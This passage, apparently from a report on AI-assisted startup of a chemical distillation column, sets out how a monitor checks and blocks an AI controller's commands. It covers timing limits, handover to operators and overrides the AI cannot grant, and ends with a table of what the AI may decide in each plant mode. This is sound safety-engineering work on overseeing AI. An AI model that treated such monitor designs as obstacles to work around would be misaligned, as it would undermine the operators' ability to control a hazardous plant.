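Kubosawa and colleagues' 2022 study of the methanol column provides more direct evidence about training data. They estimated the purity of the column's feed, which no instrument measured continuously. A program trained to map readings directly to purity had a mean squared error of 299 on a day of real operation. An agent that learned to adjust a simulator until it matched the plant had an error of 4.0 with the same amount of simulated training data, and one that also used real data had an error of 2.3. But the agents'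 estimates fluctuated widely just after the column had started, when a startup controller most needs a good estimate, because the column's internal state was not yet known.

Plant documents might replace some of the missing data. Zong, Jia and He (2026) propose in *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* that a language model read these documents before training and list which readings each action affects, in which direction and after what delay. A numerical controller then learns with this list as a guide, and the language model takes no part in running the plant. Zong and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test and claim no safety guarantee.

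During a startup, an action can have the opposite of its usual effect, so a list of usual effects could be wrong, even though the idea is attractive. The list would probably include opening the bottom outlet as a way to lower the level, but at Texas City the level kept rising for several minutes after the outlet was opened.

### Blocking a step

At run time, the AI sends its commands to a monitor, which checks each proposed step against its record of what has happened and the plant's present state. The monitor either passes the command on or returns it with a reason. Interlocks act after the monitor and can override a command it has allowed. A stuck valve may not respond to any of them, including the interlocks.

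The plant keeps changing after a command is blocked, as liquid enters and heat builds up while the AI generates another command. In *OperAItor*, most of the checks send no new command after repeated rejections, yet 18 of the 20 scenarios end in a plant stop if nobody acts. "No action" is therefore safe only if the plant is already in a hold state or the existing controls will take it to one.

The monitor has to block early enough for the fallback to work. Let $H$ be the set of states from which the fallback can still reach a hold state safely, and let $R_\Delta(s,a)$ be all the states the plant might pass through in a time $\Delta$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The monitor should permit the action only if

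$$R_\Delta(s,a) \subseteq H,$$

where $\Delta$ is the time until the next decision has taken effect. Suppose the column is filling at up to 52 cubic metres an hour, the AI decides every five minutes, and the feed valve takes a minute to close. Up to 5.2 cubic metres can enter before the next decision takes effect. With a limit of 21 cubic metres, the monitor must refuse to continue filling once the column holds more than 15.8. Checking more often would let it fill further.

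How long the AI takes to decide also matters. In *OperAItor*, a failed reflux pump stops the plant in 414 seconds without intervention. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took 405 seconds on average to decide, which would leave about nine seconds to notice the failure and start the spare pump. GPT-5 nano took about eight seconds without a check and 118 with the simulation check. These delays did no harm in the experiments because the simulated plant was paused during each decision.

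*From Detection to Action* (2026) sets a deadline for such decisions, after which control passes to the safety system if the agents haven't found a safe plan. This is a good rule as long as the safety system's response suits the plant's state. The hold state that follows needs its own checks and time limit, as the explosion at Torrance showed. In four *OperAItor* scenarios with lost condenser cooling, none of the single actions tested kept the plant within its limits. A controller must be able to recognise such a case and call for help or a controlled shutdown.

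### Passing control to a person in mid-sequence

An operator called for help may not have time to take over safely. If the column is at 155 °C and warming by 30 °C an hour, it will reach 160 °C in ten minutes, but an operator might need 15 minutes to work out what has happened. The automatic system should therefore put the column in a hold state before handing over control, unless the time remaining is clearly longer than the operator needs.

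The monitor already keeps most of the record that the person taking over needs:

- the current mode, and the readings that support it
- each step, marked as commanded or confirmed
- every bypass or override in force
- the step that the monitor blocked, and why
- the time left before the hold state stops being safe
- hand valves that someone still needs to check

Control should pass only when a named person accepts it, and the fallback continues until then. If nobody accepts control before the hold expires, the plant moves to the next fallback, which for the column is to drain and cool.

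The valves also must not jump when control is transferred. Ordinary controllers prevent this with bumpless transfer, in which a controller returning from manual to automatic sets its internal memory to match the valve's present position. A sequence needs something similar, so the monitor should keep recording while a person is in charge. Otherwise, its record of completed steps will be out of date. When the AI takes over again, it should treat any step it can't confirm as not done and re-enter the sequence only through a mode whose entry conditions the plant meets.

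A person may also need to carry out a step that the monitor has blocked, for example because a sensor has failed. This should require a deliberate override with a stated reason and an expiry time. The AI should not be able to grant an override.

### The case for automation and the case for people

Software doesn't get tired, skip a step or rush at the end of a shift. Experienced operators are also becoming scarcer. In 2019, Kubosawa and colleagues cited the rapid retirement of such operators in Japan as a reason for developing their system.

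The opposing argument is that startups are rare and irregular, so human judgement matters most there and automation has the least evidence behind it. The alkylation crew avoided damaging a pump by relying on their own knowledge rather than the written procedure. An operator who smells gas or hears an unusual noise has information that no controller receives. Also, if software performs every routine startup, people will take over only the difficult ones, with little recent practice.

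Bridges and Clark's error rates can show how much this loss of practice matters. At 1 error in 100 tasks, the chance of at least one error in 30 manual tasks was 26%. If software takes over 20 tasks and performs them perfectly, the chance of an error in the remaining ten is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%.$$

This is a large improvement, but it disappears if lack of practice raises the error rate on those ten tasks to about 3 in 100. Their figure for people who are tired, rushed and out of practice is 1 in 10. At that rate, the chance of at least one error rises to 65%, much worse than with no automation. A plant that automates its startups therefore needs to keep its operators in practice, probably on a training simulator.

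Human judgement isn't always better. The operators at Moerdijk believed that a reaction couldn't happen, and they added heat. A controller with the same belief about the catalyst would probably have done the same. A fixed limit on the heating rate or the pressure might have stopped either of them.

The strongest arguments for automation are that it skips fewer steps and reduces haste, but these support conventional sequence logic as much as AI. Beyond that, AI could add faster ramps and better responses to situations the programmed sequence doesn't cover. Simulations provide some evidence for faster ramps. Better responses would be more valuable, but no trial described here tested them during a startup.

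### A division of decisions for the column

For the illustrative column, a cautious specification could give the AI different powers in different modes:

| Situation | What the AI may decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purging | Nothing | Ending the purge early can leave a flammable mixture, and a fixed purge costs little time |
| Filling | Feed rate, within a checked range | The limit on contents applies at any rate in the range |
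| Heating up | Heating rate, within a checked range | This is one of the longest steps, so tuning it can save the most time |
| Hot hold | Whether to propose resuming or draining | A person has to confirm that the fault is gone |
| Tripped | Which permitted route to propose | The equipment may be damaged in ways that no instrument shows |
| Any mode | When to request a hold or a stop | Refusing a request to stop could be dangerous |

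When the AI requests a stop, the request should trigger a procedure that engineers have already written and checked, not one the AI improvises. The monitor should never block these requests, but someone should review how often the AI makes them, since each stop leads to another startup.
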